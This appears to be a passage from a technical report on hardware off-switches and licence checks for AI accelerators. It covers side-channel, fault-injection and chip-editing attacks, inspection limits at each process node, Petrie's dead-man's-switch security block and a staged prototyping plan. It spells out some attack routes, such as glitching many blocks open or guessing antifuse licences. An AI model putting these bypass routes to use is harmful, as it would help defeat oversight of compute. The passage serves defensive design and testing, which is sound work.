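| Random numbers and chip identity | How the circuit tests and processes raw bits | Timing noise and differences between transistors |
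| Resistance to probing and editing | How the circuit reacts to an alarm | Width, spacing and depth of the wires |

### Power draw that reveals secrets

When a gate's output switches from 0 to 1, the gate draws about *CV*² of energy from the power supply, where *C* is the capacitance of the output and its attached wires and *V* is the supply voltage. The data determine which gates switch, so an attacker who records the power draw can sometimes work out a secret key. WADJET's gate holds such a key, but each security block in Petrie's main off-switch design stores only the public key it needs to check licences.

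FPGAs have long programmable wires with high capacitance. Kuon and Rose found that they use far more switching power than a custom chip on the same node, so their data-dependent signal is probably stronger. The signal should be weaker on a 130 nm chip and weaker still on a FinFET chip. Lowering the supply from the 1.2 V of IHP's 130 nm process to about 0.75 V, a typical value for FinFETs, cuts *CV*² by 60%, and the drop in capacitance cuts it further.

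An attacker can make up for a weak signal by averaging more measurements. Against an unprotected circuit, the number needed grows roughly as (noise / signal)², so it quadruples if the signal halves and the noise stays the same.

The usual defence, masking, splits each secret bit into random parts. A 1 might become 0, 1 and 0, which combine to give 1 under XOR (an operation that outputs 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1). If each small circuit receives only two of the three parts, its average power draw does not depend on the secret. An attacker then has to combine leakage from at least two places, and halving the signal multiplies the number of measurements needed by about 16. The masking scheme is part of the RTL, but how much it protects the secret depends on the chip's noise.

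In *Side-Channel Hardware Trojan for Provably-Secure SCA-Protected Implementations*, Ghandali, Moos and colleagues (2019) tested whether a dishonest manufacturer could hide a weakness in a chip's masking that a certification laboratory would miss. They put a masked version of the small cipher PRESENT on two chips, one made at 90 nm and the other at 65 nm. The masking worked in normal operation. Outside the chips' specified operating range, the hidden weakness made both vulnerable, though the 65 nm chip leaked clearly less.

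An earlier version on an FPGA had needed no extra logic, only different routing for some signals. The two chips needed a few extra cells, which took up less than half a per cent of the cipher's area. The masking and the hidden weakness both worked on the chips, as expected from the FPGA version. But the FPGA version had not shown that extra cells would be needed, and nobody could have used its power measurements to predict how strong the leakage would be at either node.

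Chips also draw a small static current when nothing is switching, and this depends on the data too. Moos reported in 2019 that static current was about ten times as informative on a 65 nm chip as on a 90 nm chip made from identical RTL. In these experiments, the smaller node increased this kind of information leakage while reducing another. A team that had tested static current only at 90 nm would have underestimated the leakage at 65 nm. Extending this trend to 7 nm would be guesswork, because chips at that node use FinFETs, which control static current better than flat transistors do.

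Engineers can look for leakage before manufacture by simulating the power draw of a finished layout. *Kalyna Block Cipher* (2026), which covers hardware for a Ukrainian encryption standard, does this for two groups of inputs and compares them at each moment:

*t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂)

Here *m* is the average power of a group, *s* its standard deviation and *n* the number of measurements. A value above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as a leak. One countermeasure reduced the leakage but required slightly more hardware.

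A pass means little unless the number of measurements is given, because *t* grows with the square root of that number. A circuit with a *t* of 1 after 10,000 measurements would reach about 10 after a million. *Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware* (2026) warns that passing shows only that one set-up detected no leakage. Simulations also leave out physical detail, so *Design Tools for Side-Channel-Aware Implementations* (2021) recommends a separate check at every stage of design.

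### Errors that an attacker causes

Disturbing a chip's power supply or clock causes errors when a signal arrives too late for the next clock tick, so how easily these attacks succeed depends on the timing margin. For laser attacks, it depends on the charge that holds a bit in place, which is roughly capacitance times voltage (*C* × *V*).

Wiring causes a much larger share of the delay on an FPGA than on a fabricated chip, so the smallest timing margins may be in different places. A drop in voltage might therefore break the licence check first on one and the counter first on the other. A fault on an FPGA can also change the configuration memory, and the circuit then stays wrong until someone reloads the configuration. Fixed logic cannot fail this way, so FPGA tests may exaggerate the damage a fault would do to a fabricated chip.

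Bits hold less charge on a FinFET chip than on a 130 nm chip, which should make them easier to flip. But a thin fin also collects less of the charge that a laser releases, so only measurements can show which effect is larger. A laser spot of a given size also covers more gates at smaller nodes. A spot 1 µm wide covers about a fifth of a small NAND gate in SkyWater's 130 nm process, but 20 or more such gates at 7 nm, where each takes up roughly 0.03–0.04 µm².

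Suppose a designer protects a 32-bit licence counter by storing a second copy and stopping the accelerator if the copies differ. On an FPGA, a team can flip each of the 64 bits in turn and confirm that the circuit stops the accelerator every time. The team can also flip every possible pair of bits, 2,016 in all. The circuit will miss 32 of these pairs, because flipping the same bit in both copies leaves the copies equal.

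These results carry over to any chip made from the same RTL, but the probability that a fault flips a given pair of bits depends on the process node and the layout. At 130 nm, a laser can hit one gate at a time, so it might rarely flip both copies of a bit if they are a micrometre apart. At 7 nm, it might often flip both at that distance. The protection could therefore work on the 130 nm chip and fail on the 7 nm chip unless the layout keeps the copies well apart.

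### Random numbers and chip identity

A licence scheme often needs random numbers so that nobody can reuse an old licence. One common source is a ring oscillator, a loop of gates whose output keeps switching between 0 and 1. Heat makes each cycle slightly longer or shorter than the last, and these variations add up.

Suppose each cycle of an oscillator varies randomly in length by 0.2%. After *n* cycles, the total variation is about 0.2% × √*n* of a cycle, so it takes 62,500 cycles to reach half a cycle. If the variation on another chip is only 0.1%, reaching half a cycle takes 250,000 cycles. A circuit that still read the oscillator after 62,500 cycles would produce partly predictable bits on that chip, even though its RTL was unchanged and it had passed every test on the first platform.

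Ring oscillators on FPGAs consist of lookup tables and programmable wires, whose delays and noise differ from those of the gates on a custom chip. Gates made at 130 nm also differ from those made in a FinFET process. An FPGA prototype can show that the circuit rejects a stuck or heavily biased source. To find out how much randomness the source supplies, designers need to test the finished chip at different temperatures and voltages, since an attacker might change either.

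Identity circuits depend on small permanent differences between transistors. For transistors of the same type, the spread is roughly

*σ* = *A* / √(*W* × *L*)

where *W* and *L* are the width and length of the transistor and *A* is a constant for the process. If *A* stayed the same, a transistor with a quarter of the area would have twice the spread, which would help to tell chips apart. It does not stay the same, however. FinFETs usually have very few added impurity atoms in the channel, and the random placement of such atoms is a major source of variation in older transistors.

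On an FPGA, differences in wire length can mask these small variations. If longer wires make the same oscillator the slower one on every board, every board will produce the same bit. Another type of identity circuit reads the random values in memory at power-up. Many FPGAs overwrite their memory blocks while loading the configuration, so researchers cannot test this type on those FPGAs.

Good identity bits differ between two chips about half the time and rarely change on the same chip. Forty dies from a 130 nm shuttle give 780 pairs to compare, which is enough to reveal a badly biased circuit, but results at 130 nm don't show how a FinFET version will behave.

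### Reading and editing a chip directly

To read or change a signal directly, an attacker has to reach the wire that carries it. The usual tool is a focused ion beam, a narrow stream of charged atoms that can remove or deposit material. Chip companies use focused ion beam machines to find and repair faults in prototypes. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, note that these machines are becoming cheaper.

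Tamper resistance and inspection depend on how wide the chip's wires are and how deep they lie. The finest wires are around 150 nm wide at the 130 nm node, about 20 nm at 7 nm and about 15 nm at 5 nm. An FPGA prototype provides almost no evidence about physically editing a chip's wires, because its own wires follow the FPGA maker's layout and an attacker could more easily target the configuration file.

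Petrie defends the off-switch by arguing that features below 7 nm are smaller than most common editing tools can resolve. Editing them is likely to be difficult. The usual gallium beam can be only a few nanometres wide, but it makes a wider hole, and stray atoms damage the surrounding material. On a 5 nm chip, the next wire is only about 15 nm away. The target may also lie under more than ten layers of metal.

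The claim is too strong if it means that nobody can edit such a chip. Even the finest wires on a 7 nm chip are about three times that width, and those in the upper layers are wider. Petrie's source for the limits of gallium beams concerns the 14 nm process, so it does not show where editing becomes impossible below 7 nm. An attacker can also approach from the back of the chip, where until recently there was usually no wiring in the way.

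Newer tools further weaken Petrie's claim. A helium beam can be about half a nanometre wide and a neon beam about two, both much narrower than any wire. But helium removes material slowly and can form bubbles in the silicon, so a beam fine enough to hit the target may still ruin the transistors beside it. The evidence supports a weaker version of the claim, that smaller features make each edit slower and more likely to destroy the chip. A state with its own laboratory could still succeed on some chips.

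A 130 nm sample is most useful if expert attackers fail to disable its licence circuit. They can easily reach the wires at that node, so the protection must come from the design itself, for example from requiring many edits at once. A FinFET version with the same structure should benefit too. If they succeed, the test provides little evidence about how hard the same edit would be at 5 nm.

The two main kinds of defence against probing are a shield of fine wires over the sensitive circuits and a detector that raises an alarm when someone probes or edits them, according to *A Survey and Perspective on Artificial Intelligence for Security-Aware Electronic Design Automation* (2022). Researchers can use an old-node chip to test whether the alarm reaches the key memory and erases it in time. How large a hole an attacker could make in the shield without being detected depends on the spacing of its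 wires, and so on the process.

### What inspectors can see at each node

Small features hinder inspectors as much as attackers. O'Gara and colleagues point out that the growing complexity of chips makes it harder for attackers to find security circuits and for defenders to spot a hidden circuit.

The best direct comparison comes from four chips that Dorschel and colleagues later studied. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* describes the original experiment. The researchers could not alter the finished chips, so Moos made small changes to the layout files. Another team then photographed the chips and compared the images with the files, without knowing what the changes were or where they had been made.

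The team found 37 of the 40 changes, including every one at 90, 65 and 40 nm. The three it missed were at 28 nm, and all were among six extremely small changes. With so few cases, the true miss rate for such changes could be anywhere from 12% to 88%, at 95% confidence. On the 28 nm chip, a single speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells. Steffen Becker, one of the researchers, told COMPAMED, a medical technology trade fair, that the team had found every added cell at all four nodes.

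Dorschel and colleagues tested whether better microscopes would solve the problem. They located the vias, the vertical connections that appear as bright dots, in up to 50 images of each type of cell. They then compared cells of the same width but different functions, on a scale from 0 (no dots match) to 1 (all dots match).

| Node | Average similarity | Pairs with a score of 1 | Changes missed in the original test |
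|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0.35 | 1 | 0 |
| 65 nm | 0.37 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 nm | 0.37 | 1 | 0 |
| 28 nm | 0.50 | 5 | 3 |

Their new method found all 40 changes, so better software could correct the three original misses. The method still cannot distinguish between two cells with the same pattern of dots. Most of these pairs have opposite functions, such as an inverter and a buffer, which passes its input on unchanged. Dorschel and colleagues conclude that the problem comes mainly from the cell library rather than from poor images. The 65 nm library had better results than the 90 nm one on perfect matches, so node size is not the only factor.

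In layouts of Ibex, a small open RISC-V processor, they also found that swapping only three cells at 65 nm, or two at 28 nm, disabled the checks that keep ordinary software away from protected data. They tested the altered layouts only in simulation. A processor that checks AI licences could be vulnerable to similar changes.

One remedy is to leave one cell of each look-alike pair out of the design. Dorschel and colleagues expect this to have very little effect on the chip's area or speed. If the kit and the layout are open, an inspector can check the cell library for such pairs before manufacture. Imaging that reveals impurities in the silicon might also tell the cells apart, but covering a whole chip this way would be expensive.

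Larger chips are also harder to inspect. The Bochum team's picture of the 65 nm chip combined 4,225 images and covered about 571,000 cells, or 135 per image. If an H100 averages eight transistors per cell, it has about 10 billion cells and would need 74 million such images. At one image per second, this would take more than two years. At the team's rate of about 500 false alarms per 1.5 million cells, the inspection would produce over 3 million. Memory would be easier to check because it repeats the same pattern, but inspecting a whole accelerator would still take a great deal of work.

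A circuit the size of WADJET's gate would need only about 500 to 1,300 images, counting each logic gate as one cell. The inspector would also have to check the circuit's connections to the rest of the chip, since someone could leave the circuit intact and build a path around it. The Bochum images show only the lowest layers, where the cells are, so detecting a changed wire higher up would require images of the higher layers too.

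X-rays can show a chip's wiring in three dimensions. In *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026) imaged part of a 130 nm chip with a laboratory machine at NIST, the US standards institute. They scanned about 1,200 µm³ in just over 10 hours, compared with about 240 hours for the same region using their previous detector. The 75–80 nm resolution was enough to see wires 160 nm wide but would not be enough for the finest wires on a FinFET chip.

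Even this faster method is slow for a whole chip. The team had thinned the sample to six circuit layers with a total thickness of 3.32 µm. One square millimetre at that thickness contains about 2,800 regions of the same size and would take more than three years to scan. Fonseca and colleagues think they could have obtained similar images in under two hours, which would reduce the total to less than eight months. Several machines could share the work, but nobody could put the thinned chip back into service.

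Particle accelerators produce much brighter X-rays. Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* reports a resolution of 4 nm on a piece of a commercial chip. According to *High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography* (2024), the images showed the chip's design down to single transistors. But the piece was less than 5 µm across, and an H100 has about 40 million times its area. Electron microscopes can resolve even finer detail. *3D atomic-scale metrology of strain relaxation and roughness in Gate-All-Around transistors* describes near-atomic images of prototype transistors with channels 5 nm thick. Inspectors can therefore see the features of any current node, but only over a tiny part of the chip.

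In their Oxford study of semiconductor manufacturing, Ilhan and colleagues recommend several layers of protection, with the strictest checks for the most critical chips. Under a treaty, inspectors could examine verification chips closely and check accelerators mainly by sampling. They also propose that neutral organisations carry out the checks. Petrie and colleagues doubt that major powers would agree on a neutral inspector, but each side could photograph its own random sample of an openly designed 130 nm chip.

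This is an argument for putting verification circuits on a separate chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that engineers could then also improve the circuits' security without delaying the AI chip. An old-node chip would be slow, but it might not have to repeat all the work. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) explores a scheme in which a fast, untrusted chip produces mathematical proofs that its results are correct, and a slower, trusted chip checks the proofs.

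The large wires that help the inspector would also help an attacker edit the verification chip after installation. To counter this, a treaty could require inspectors to take back random chips for imaging, or require a protective enclosure around the chip and the accelerator.

### Testing enclosures around real accelerators

A tamper-detecting enclosure senses changes to the enclosure itself, so detection doesn't depend on the process node of the chips inside. A university can therefore test one on a server it already owns, without a tapeout or the accelerator maker's cooperation. O'Gara and colleagues report that existing tamper protections have had little testing on high-performance AI chips. Much of the research deals with smart cards and microcontrollers, which produce far less heat.

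Three methods can detect a breach of the enclosure around the equipment. A mesh of fine conductors can surround the equipment, so that a hole changes the mesh's electrical properties. A radio transmitter can fill the enclosure with waves, whose reflections change if someone opens it or moves something inside. The enclosure can also act as a physically unclonable function, in which small manufacturing differences in its material supply a secret key. Damage changes the material, so the equipment can no longer recover the key. This method protects stored data even without power, while a mesh or radio sensor needs a battery when the server is off or in transit.

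Heat is one of the first things to test. The accelerators in a server with eight H100s, each using up to 700 watts, produce up to 5.6 kilowatts of heat. If the cooling air warms by 15 °C, the enclosure needs about 310 litres of air per second, and openings large enough for that much air are difficult to protect. Water warming by the same amount could remove the heat at just over 5 litres per minute, through two narrow pipes.

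Researchers could run real training jobs in the enclosure and record whether the accelerators slow down. They could then make holes of different sizes and measure how often the sensors detect them. They could replace the accelerators with electric heaters of the same power to avoid risking expensive hardware in destructive tests. The heaters would reproduce the temperature but not the radio noise of a working server, so the final tests would still need real accelerators.

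False alarms could be as troublesome as missed attacks. Fans, moving coolant and temperature changes might all disturb a radio sensor, and a false alarm could erase the key that an accelerator needs to start. In a cluster of 100,000 accelerators with eight per enclosure, if each of the 12,500 enclosures averaged one false alarm every ten years, the operator would get more than three a day. To show with 95% confidence that the rate per enclosure is no higher than this, a team would need about 30 enclosure-years without a false alarm, for example 60 enclosures for six months.

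## One off-switch circuit from simulation to a leading-edge chip

Petrie's off-switch proposal describes a security block that includes the licence counter from the earlier examples, in enough detail for others to check the block's size and plan prototypes. Nobody appears to have published a prototype of the whole block, although other people have built several of its parts.

### How one security block works

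The block is a dead man's switch, which stops the accelerator unless permission keeps arriving. A switch that waited for an "off" signal would be simpler, but whoever held a stolen or hidden chip could block the signal. Each block works on its own:

1. At power-on, it sets its usage allowance to zero.
2. It generates a 128-bit random number, called a nonce, and sends it to an authoriser, such as a regulator or a treaty body.
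3. The authoriser signs the nonce with a private key and returns the signature, which is the licence.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key wired permanently into the chip. If the signature is valid, the block raises its allowance by a fixed amount.
5. It counts the allowance down with each necessary operation and stops at zero.

The necessary operation can be as simple as sending a data packet left if its address starts with 0 and right if it starts with 1.

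An accelerator's allowance returns to zero when it is unplugged, so a thief who unplugs one locks it. The same reset could lock out an honest operator. Petrie suggests licences that last for days to carry a data centre through a network failure, but they would not help if the power also failed.

If a block performs its operation on every tick of a 2 GHz clock, a 32-bit allowance counter lasts 2.1 seconds. Petrie assumes two licences a day, so each licence must cover 12 hours, which would take 47 bits if the block worked continuously. A smaller counter would do if the block counted only every thousandth or millionth operation.

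An old licence would work again only if a block repeated its nonce. For a million chips over five years, with 36 trillion licences in all, Petrie calculates a chance of about 10⁻²⁵ that a new nonce matches an old licence. The formula uses 1,000 blocks per chip, which would give only 3.6 trillion licences, while the stated total fits the 10,000 blocks that Petrie uses to estimate the area. This slip does not affect the conclusion.

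A faulty random number generator would be a greater danger. The masks contain the public key, so every chip made from them accepts the same licences, and an attacker could collect licences from all of them. If the generators produced only 2⁴⁵ (about 35 trillion) different nonces, a new nonce would often match an old licence. With 80 unpredictable bits, the chance of a match would be about 3 in 100 billion, so even quite a poor generator would be adequate as long as it didn't fail badly.

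The authoriser's workload is manageable. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each would need 231,000 signatures per second. Xilinx's *ECDSA nistp256* describes an FPGA circuit that produces a signature in about 0.11 milliseconds, so 26 circuits could keep up. Each chip would send out 160 kB of nonces per round. Petrie puts this at about 10 kB, which is closer to the amount for 1,000 blocks, and notes that owners of isolated data centres may fear leaks. The owners could not easily tell whether the random-looking nonces contained encrypted data.

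### Checking the size estimate

Petrie's main design uses ECDSA, a common signature method. A licence consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*. To check it, the block calculates

*w* = *s*⁻¹ mod *n*

*X* = (*e* × *w* mod *n*) *P* + (*r* × *w* mod *n*) *Q*

where *e* is a hash of the nonce, *P* is a fixed point on an elliptic curve, *Q* is the public key (another point), and *n* is a fixed large prime. The licence is valid if the *x*-coordinate of *X*, reduced modulo *n*, equals *r*. Multiplying a point by a number means adding the point to itself that many times, using the curve's own rule for addition. These multiplications take about 95% of the time, according to Wenger, Feldhofer and Felber (2010), in *Low-Resource Hardware Design of an Elliptic Curve Processor for Contactless Devices*.

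Petrie estimates that the signature circuit has roughly 9,000 gates. At four transistors per gate, this is 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would have 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

The 9,000-gate figure comes from *A Hardware Processor Supporting Elliptic Curve Cryptography for Less than 9 kGEs*, which reports the size and time for one point multiplication. A signature check needs two such multiplications, plus a hash and arithmetic modulo *n*. In *Exploring the Design Space of Prime Field vs. Binary Field ECC-Hardware Implementations*, the same two engineers, Wenger and Hutter (2011), extended a similar processor from point multiplication to complete signature checks, which increased its size from 9,301 to 16,618 gates.

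The next table applies Petrie's method to four published circuits. The times assume a 1 GHz clock.

| Circuit | Gates | Clock cycles | Time | 10,000 copies as share of H100's transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie's source: one point multiplication, 163-bit | 8,958 | 285,000 | 0.3 ms | 0.45% |
| Wenger and colleagues: full check, 192-bit | 13,620 | 2.6 million | 2.6 ms | 0.68% |
| Wenger and Hutter: full check, 192-bit | 15,747 | 1.4 million | 1.4 ms | 0.79% |
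| Wenger and Hutter: full check, 191-bit | 16,618 | 0.9 million | 0.9 ms | 0.83% |

All these circuits use keys shorter than the 256 bits that are usual today. Breaking a key of *b* bits takes about 2^(*b*/2) steps, and a state that broke the authoriser's key could unlock every chip that accepts it. The work of a signature check grows roughly with the cube of the key length, so a 256-bit version of the 15,747-gate circuit would need about 3.4 million cycles, as well as more memory. With the nonce generator and the allowance counter, 20,000 gates is a reasonable estimate for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would then take up 1% of the H100's transistors, which is twice Petrie's estimate but still a small share.

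That figure depends on compact memory. The 15,747-gate circuit has 174 words of 16 bits in a ready-made memory block. Building this memory from flip-flops, at six gates per bit, would increase the circuit to nearly 30,000 gates. Almost half of the circuit is a fixed program for its small processor, so neighbouring blocks could save space by sharing one copy. But then an attacker could target several blocks at once, which the design is meant to prevent.

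Spending a few milliseconds on licence checks twice a day would not slow the accelerator, especially if each block requested a new licence before the old one expired. Power could be more of a problem. At 130 nm, Wenger and Hutter's 192-bit circuit uses 57 microjoules per check. If 10,000 copies ran at once at 1 GHz, they would draw about 400 watts for 1.4 milliseconds. A circuit made on a modern process would need much less power, and the blocks could run their checks at different times.

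### Blocks without public-key signatures

Petrie suggests mixing several designs on each chip, so that breaking one does not unlock everything. One alternative uses the AES cipher, with a secret key shared by the block and the authoriser. Petrie writes that an AES core protected against side channels occupies 20 µm² at 40 nm. This cannot be right, because that area would hold only about 25 to 32 small NAND gates, each of which is about 0.8 µm² in Nangate's 45 nm library and perhaps 0.6 µm² at 40 nm. That is enough for four or five flip-flops, which store one bit each, and AES works on 128 bits at a time.

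Petrie cites *A Compact AES Hardware Implementation Secure Against 1st-Order Side-Channel Attacks* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2018). Its abstract reports an area at least 55% smaller than an earlier protected design's, but gives no area in µm². Moradi, Poschmann and colleagues needed 2,400 gates for an unprotected AES circuit, which they believed was the smallest at the time. That circuit would cover about 1,500–1,900 µm² at 40 nm. Protected versions can need around 6,000 gates, so the true area is probably about 200 times Petrie's figure.

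Petrie's conclusion still holds after the correction. Even if each AES block needed 8,000 gates, 25,000 blocks would use only 1% of the H100's transistors. However, side channels might reveal the blocks' secret keys.

A third design uses no cryptography. Each block stores 10,000 secret bits in antifuses, tiny connections that close permanently when programmed, and each nonce selects 50 of them. Petrie assumes that old licences will have revealed half the bits after five years. An attacker would then have to guess about 25 bits per licence, which could take a year at one guess per second.

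This holds only if the block keeps the same nonce after a wrong guess. If it generates a new one, the attacker gets each requested bit right three-quarters of the time, since half the bits are known and half the guesses about the rest are correct. The chance of getting all 50 right is (3/4)⁵⁰, or about 1 in 1.8 million. Petrie adds a one-second delay both to generating a nonce and to checking a licence, so success would take about 41 days on average. A designer could fix the weakness in the RTL before building any hardware.

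### Related prototypes

The closest published design is in Forzani's (2026) Princeton undergraduate thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, which added a switch to the RTL of two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. The switch slows or stops the computation when a trusted monitor outside the GPU sends an encrypted 64-byte message. In tests, the switch rejected repeated messages. Checking a message takes about 1,376 cycles, roughly a thousandth of the time for a compact ECDSA check, because the switch shares a secret key with the monitor.

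Forzani's switch works the opposite way from Petrie's. The GPU runs until a message arrives, so an operator can keep it running by blocking the message. Forzani tried to hide the message in ordinary-looking sentences, but found that statistical analysis could detect them. El-Hadedy's WADJET gate requires approval before each job, but it also uses a secret key, and each accelerator has only one gate.

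Another Princeton thesis, Malek's *The AI Kill Switch* (2026), helps with choosing the necessary operation. Malek removed parts of a simulated GPU's memory system to see which cuts reduced its performance. Shared memory banks, small fast memories that many calculations use at once, were an effective target. Malek then designed a circuit that can switch banks off while the GPU is running. A security block could control this circuit.

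### Signature circuits on Tiny Tapeout

Tiny Tapeout's shuttles carry several student and hobby projects whose names suggest signature checking, but some contain very little of it. Two projects with ECC (elliptic-curve cryptography) in their names don't use an elliptic curve. Kulkarni's *ECC Scalar Multiplication* multiplies two ordinary 8-bit numbers, so the inputs 5 and 3 give 15. Tiny Tapeout's *ECC Scalar Accelerator* adds its inputs and doubles the sum, so the same inputs give 16.

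Tiny Tapeout's *Tiny_ECC* multiplies points on a real elliptic curve, but it does not check signatures. It uses 8-bit coordinates and has only 112 possible private keys, so anyone could try them all. Having so few keys also makes it useful for teaching and testing, because its simulation can compare the result for every key with a software model.

Two other projects are described as implementing the whole method, but neither description is good evidence of a working full-size signature checker. Tiny Tapeout's *ECDSA Verification* lists a hash circuit, a signature checker and key storage, but no curve or key size. Nagaraj's *Fast Authentication Accelerator* describes every main step of the check and gives a time below one millisecond. At the project's 50 MHz clock, this would be fewer than 50,000 cycles, while Wenger and Hutter's compact circuits need 18 to 28 times as many. A much larger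 circuit could be that fast, but Nagaraj gives no gate count or test results. The instructions also call for sending whole bytes through eight input pins, although the pin list reserves four of them for control signals.

Some full-size components exist. Tiny Tapeout's *SHA-256 Processor* computes a standard hash. Essenceia's *BLAKE2s Hashing Accelerator* describes how one person designed and taped out a complete circuit for another hash at 130 nm. The run that includes *Tiny_ECC* also has a circuit that computes modular inverses for a 256-bit curve, which is the operation that produces *w*.

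A complete checker would be a realistic next project. At SkyWater's density, 16,000 gates need about 0.1 mm², or 0.19 mm² if the designer builds the memory from flip-flops. That is about three to five times the area of the animated tunnel mentioned earlier. At Tiny Tapeout's 2025 price of €50 per tile, the checker would probably cost less than €1,000.

### Five stages of development

The costs below exclude salaries, packaging and test equipment. The design times are rough guesses for a small, experienced team, and the shuttle prices and delivery times come from the earlier sections.

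| Stage | Cost | Time | What to build | Claims it supports | Still untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation and formal proof | Free with open tools | 3–6 months | RTL for one block | The logic is correct | Random numbers, physical attacks |
| FPGA | A few hundred dollars | 1–3 months | A few blocks controlling a small accelerator | The logic is correct in long runs with a remote authoriser | Area, speed and power on a chip |
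| 130 or 180 nm shuttle | Under €1,000 for one block, $2,000–12,000 for dozens | 5–11 months from submission to chips | Many copies on one chip | Some resistance to attack; the chip matches its design | Behaviour of FinFETs |
| 16 or 7 nm shuttle | €33,700–49,050 for 2 mm² | 7–8 months from reservation, plus up to 18 months of design | Hundreds of blocks in a small accelerator | Acceptable cost; some resistance to attack on FinFETs | A full-size accelerator |
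| Commercial accelerator | About 1% of the chip's area, plus unknown engineering costs | Years | About 10,000 blocks | A manufacturer can build it in | Attacks by a state on the finished product |

**Simulation and proof.** A team could prove that the allowance never rises unless the signature circuit reports a valid licence, and that the operation never runs when the allowance is zero. El-Hadedy's proof for WADJET has a similar form. It is harder to prove the signature circuit correct, because each signature check takes about a million cycles.

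Ordinary tests can miss serious mistakes. The first step in Wenger and colleagues' procedure is to reject a licence if *r* or *s* is zero or too large. In 2022 a researcher revealed that recent versions of Java had omitted this check and accepted an all-zero signature for any message. If a designer made the same mistake in Petrie's block, one all-zero licence would unlock all 10,000 copies. *AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator* (2026) similarly reports that a defective circuit for ML-DSA, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers, passed the full set of standard tests. These tests compare outputs with known correct answers for only some values, and can miss faults in the logic that controls what the circuit does next.

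The same project suggests that design work is becoming cheaper. An AI assistant worked on improving the RTL in 232 logged experiments, 71.6% of which succeeded. However, ML-DSA would make the blocks larger. Its shortest standard signature is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 bytes for a 256-bit ECDSA signature.

**FPGA.** Researchers could take some of the arithmetic from *IPECC*, an open-source circuit from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI. It does full-size elliptic-curve point calculations, has protection against side-channel attacks, and works on both FPGAs and manufactured chips. A team could add the remaining steps, connect a few blocks to an open accelerator and run the system for weeks, deliberately causing network failures and power cuts. This would show whether honest operators are likely to lose access by accident.

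**An older-node shuttle.** University groups have already made chips with some of these functions. *ECC is Ready for RFID* (Hein, 2008) presents a 163-bit point-multiplication chip. NYU Abu Dhabi's *First Chip Resilient to Hardware-Level Threats* describes a chip, designed at the university and manufactured in Singapore, that hangs until someone loads a secret key. Neither chip has an allowance that runs out.

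At SkyWater's density, Cadence's largest slot could hold about 150 blocks of 20,000 gates, or somewhat fewer allowing for the chip's edge. Putting many copies on one chip would test Petrie's argument that redundancy forces an attacker who disturbs the power supply to make thousands of separate circuits fail. But the blocks share a power supply, and a block that wrongly accepts a licence stays unlocked while the attacker tries again. If each disturbance unlocked a random 0.1% of the remaining blocks, more than half would be unlocked after 693 attempts. At one attempt per signature check, this would take a few seconds.

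Petrie proposes two defences that could prevent this. The blocks could check licences at random times, so that one disturbance affects few of them, and a detector could reset the allowance whenever it detects an attack. Tests on a 130 nm chip could show whether the detector works and whether a disturbance that unlocks some blocks resets the others.

Europractice's smallest slot on a 7 nm FinFET shuttle is 2 mm². At the A100's transistor density, it would hold roughly 3,300 blocks of Petrie's size (40,000 transistors) or 1,600 of the larger blocks estimated here (80,000 transistors). The edge of the chip would take up some space, but more than a thousand blocks should still fit. All 10,000 of the larger blocks would need about 12.2 mm² and cost €292,000 at the university rate.

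The block is therefore affordable even at 7 nm, but the accelerator around it is still missing and would be expensive. A team could fill half of the 2 mm² slot with about 800 blocks and use the other half for a small open accelerator. It could then compare layouts with and without the blocks to see whether the blocks lengthen the slowest paths. This would test the design's overhead much better than a chip full of unconnected blocks.

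Even a good result on a small accelerator would not show where to put the blocks in a large commercial one. Petrie's claim that an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks assumes that a fault in any part of the chip would spoil the computation. But GPUs can work with some parts switched off. The H100 for Nvidia's SXM socket, for example, uses 132 of the design's 144 main processing units.

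If the 10,000 blocks were spread evenly over the 144 units, each unit would have about 70. An attacker who bypassed those 70 might get one unit working, with less than 1% of the chip's computing power. Blocks on shared connections, such as those to memory, would make this harder because every unit depends on those connections. Petrie recommends auditing the layout to check that several blocks control every path, but only the manufacturer of a commercial accelerator has its layout.

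## From a working prototype to a shipped accelerator

A security block that works on a university's 7 nm test chip still needs an accelerator company to build it into a product. The closest precedents are two roots of trust with open RTL. OpenTitan now ships in Chromebooks, and AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are developing Caliptra for data-centre chips. Large buyers wanted both, but they may not want a circuit that limits what they can do.

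### What the manufacturer has to do

The documents for Caliptra, a project hosted by the open-hardware group CHIPS Alliance, are a useful guide to this work because they set out what the open design leaves to the chip company. The specification, *Caliptra*, excludes five tasks: fitting in the foundry's own components, physical countermeasures, analogue circuits, testing and initialising the finished chips, and certification. A governance block would need the same work, and some of it would be harder because the block controls the accelerator's calculations.

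| Step | Can an outside academic group do it? |
|---|---|
| Connect the block to the accelerator's RTL | No, the RTL is confidential |
| Meet timing at full clock speed | No, it can only make estimates on an open accelerator |
| Place the block and supply its power | No, the layout is confidential |
| Extend factory testing | Partly: it can write tests for the block but not for the whole chip |
| Load the keys | Partly: it can rehearse the procedure on its own chips |
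| Support the firmware | Partly: it can write and review the code, but the manufacturer signs it |
| Accept the risk of disabling good chips | No |

A company that connects Caliptra has to supply memories, fuses, a source of random noise and cells that switch off the clock to idle circuits, all suited to its own process. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Integration Specification* calls for a noise source that delivers new bits at 50 kHz or more at 40 nm, and at over 400 kHz on more advanced processes. At start-up, the clock must be stable for at least ten ticks before the chip signals that power is good, and the chip must wait ten more before releasing the reset. A mistake in connecting Caliptra could make a sound design insecure or stop it from starting.

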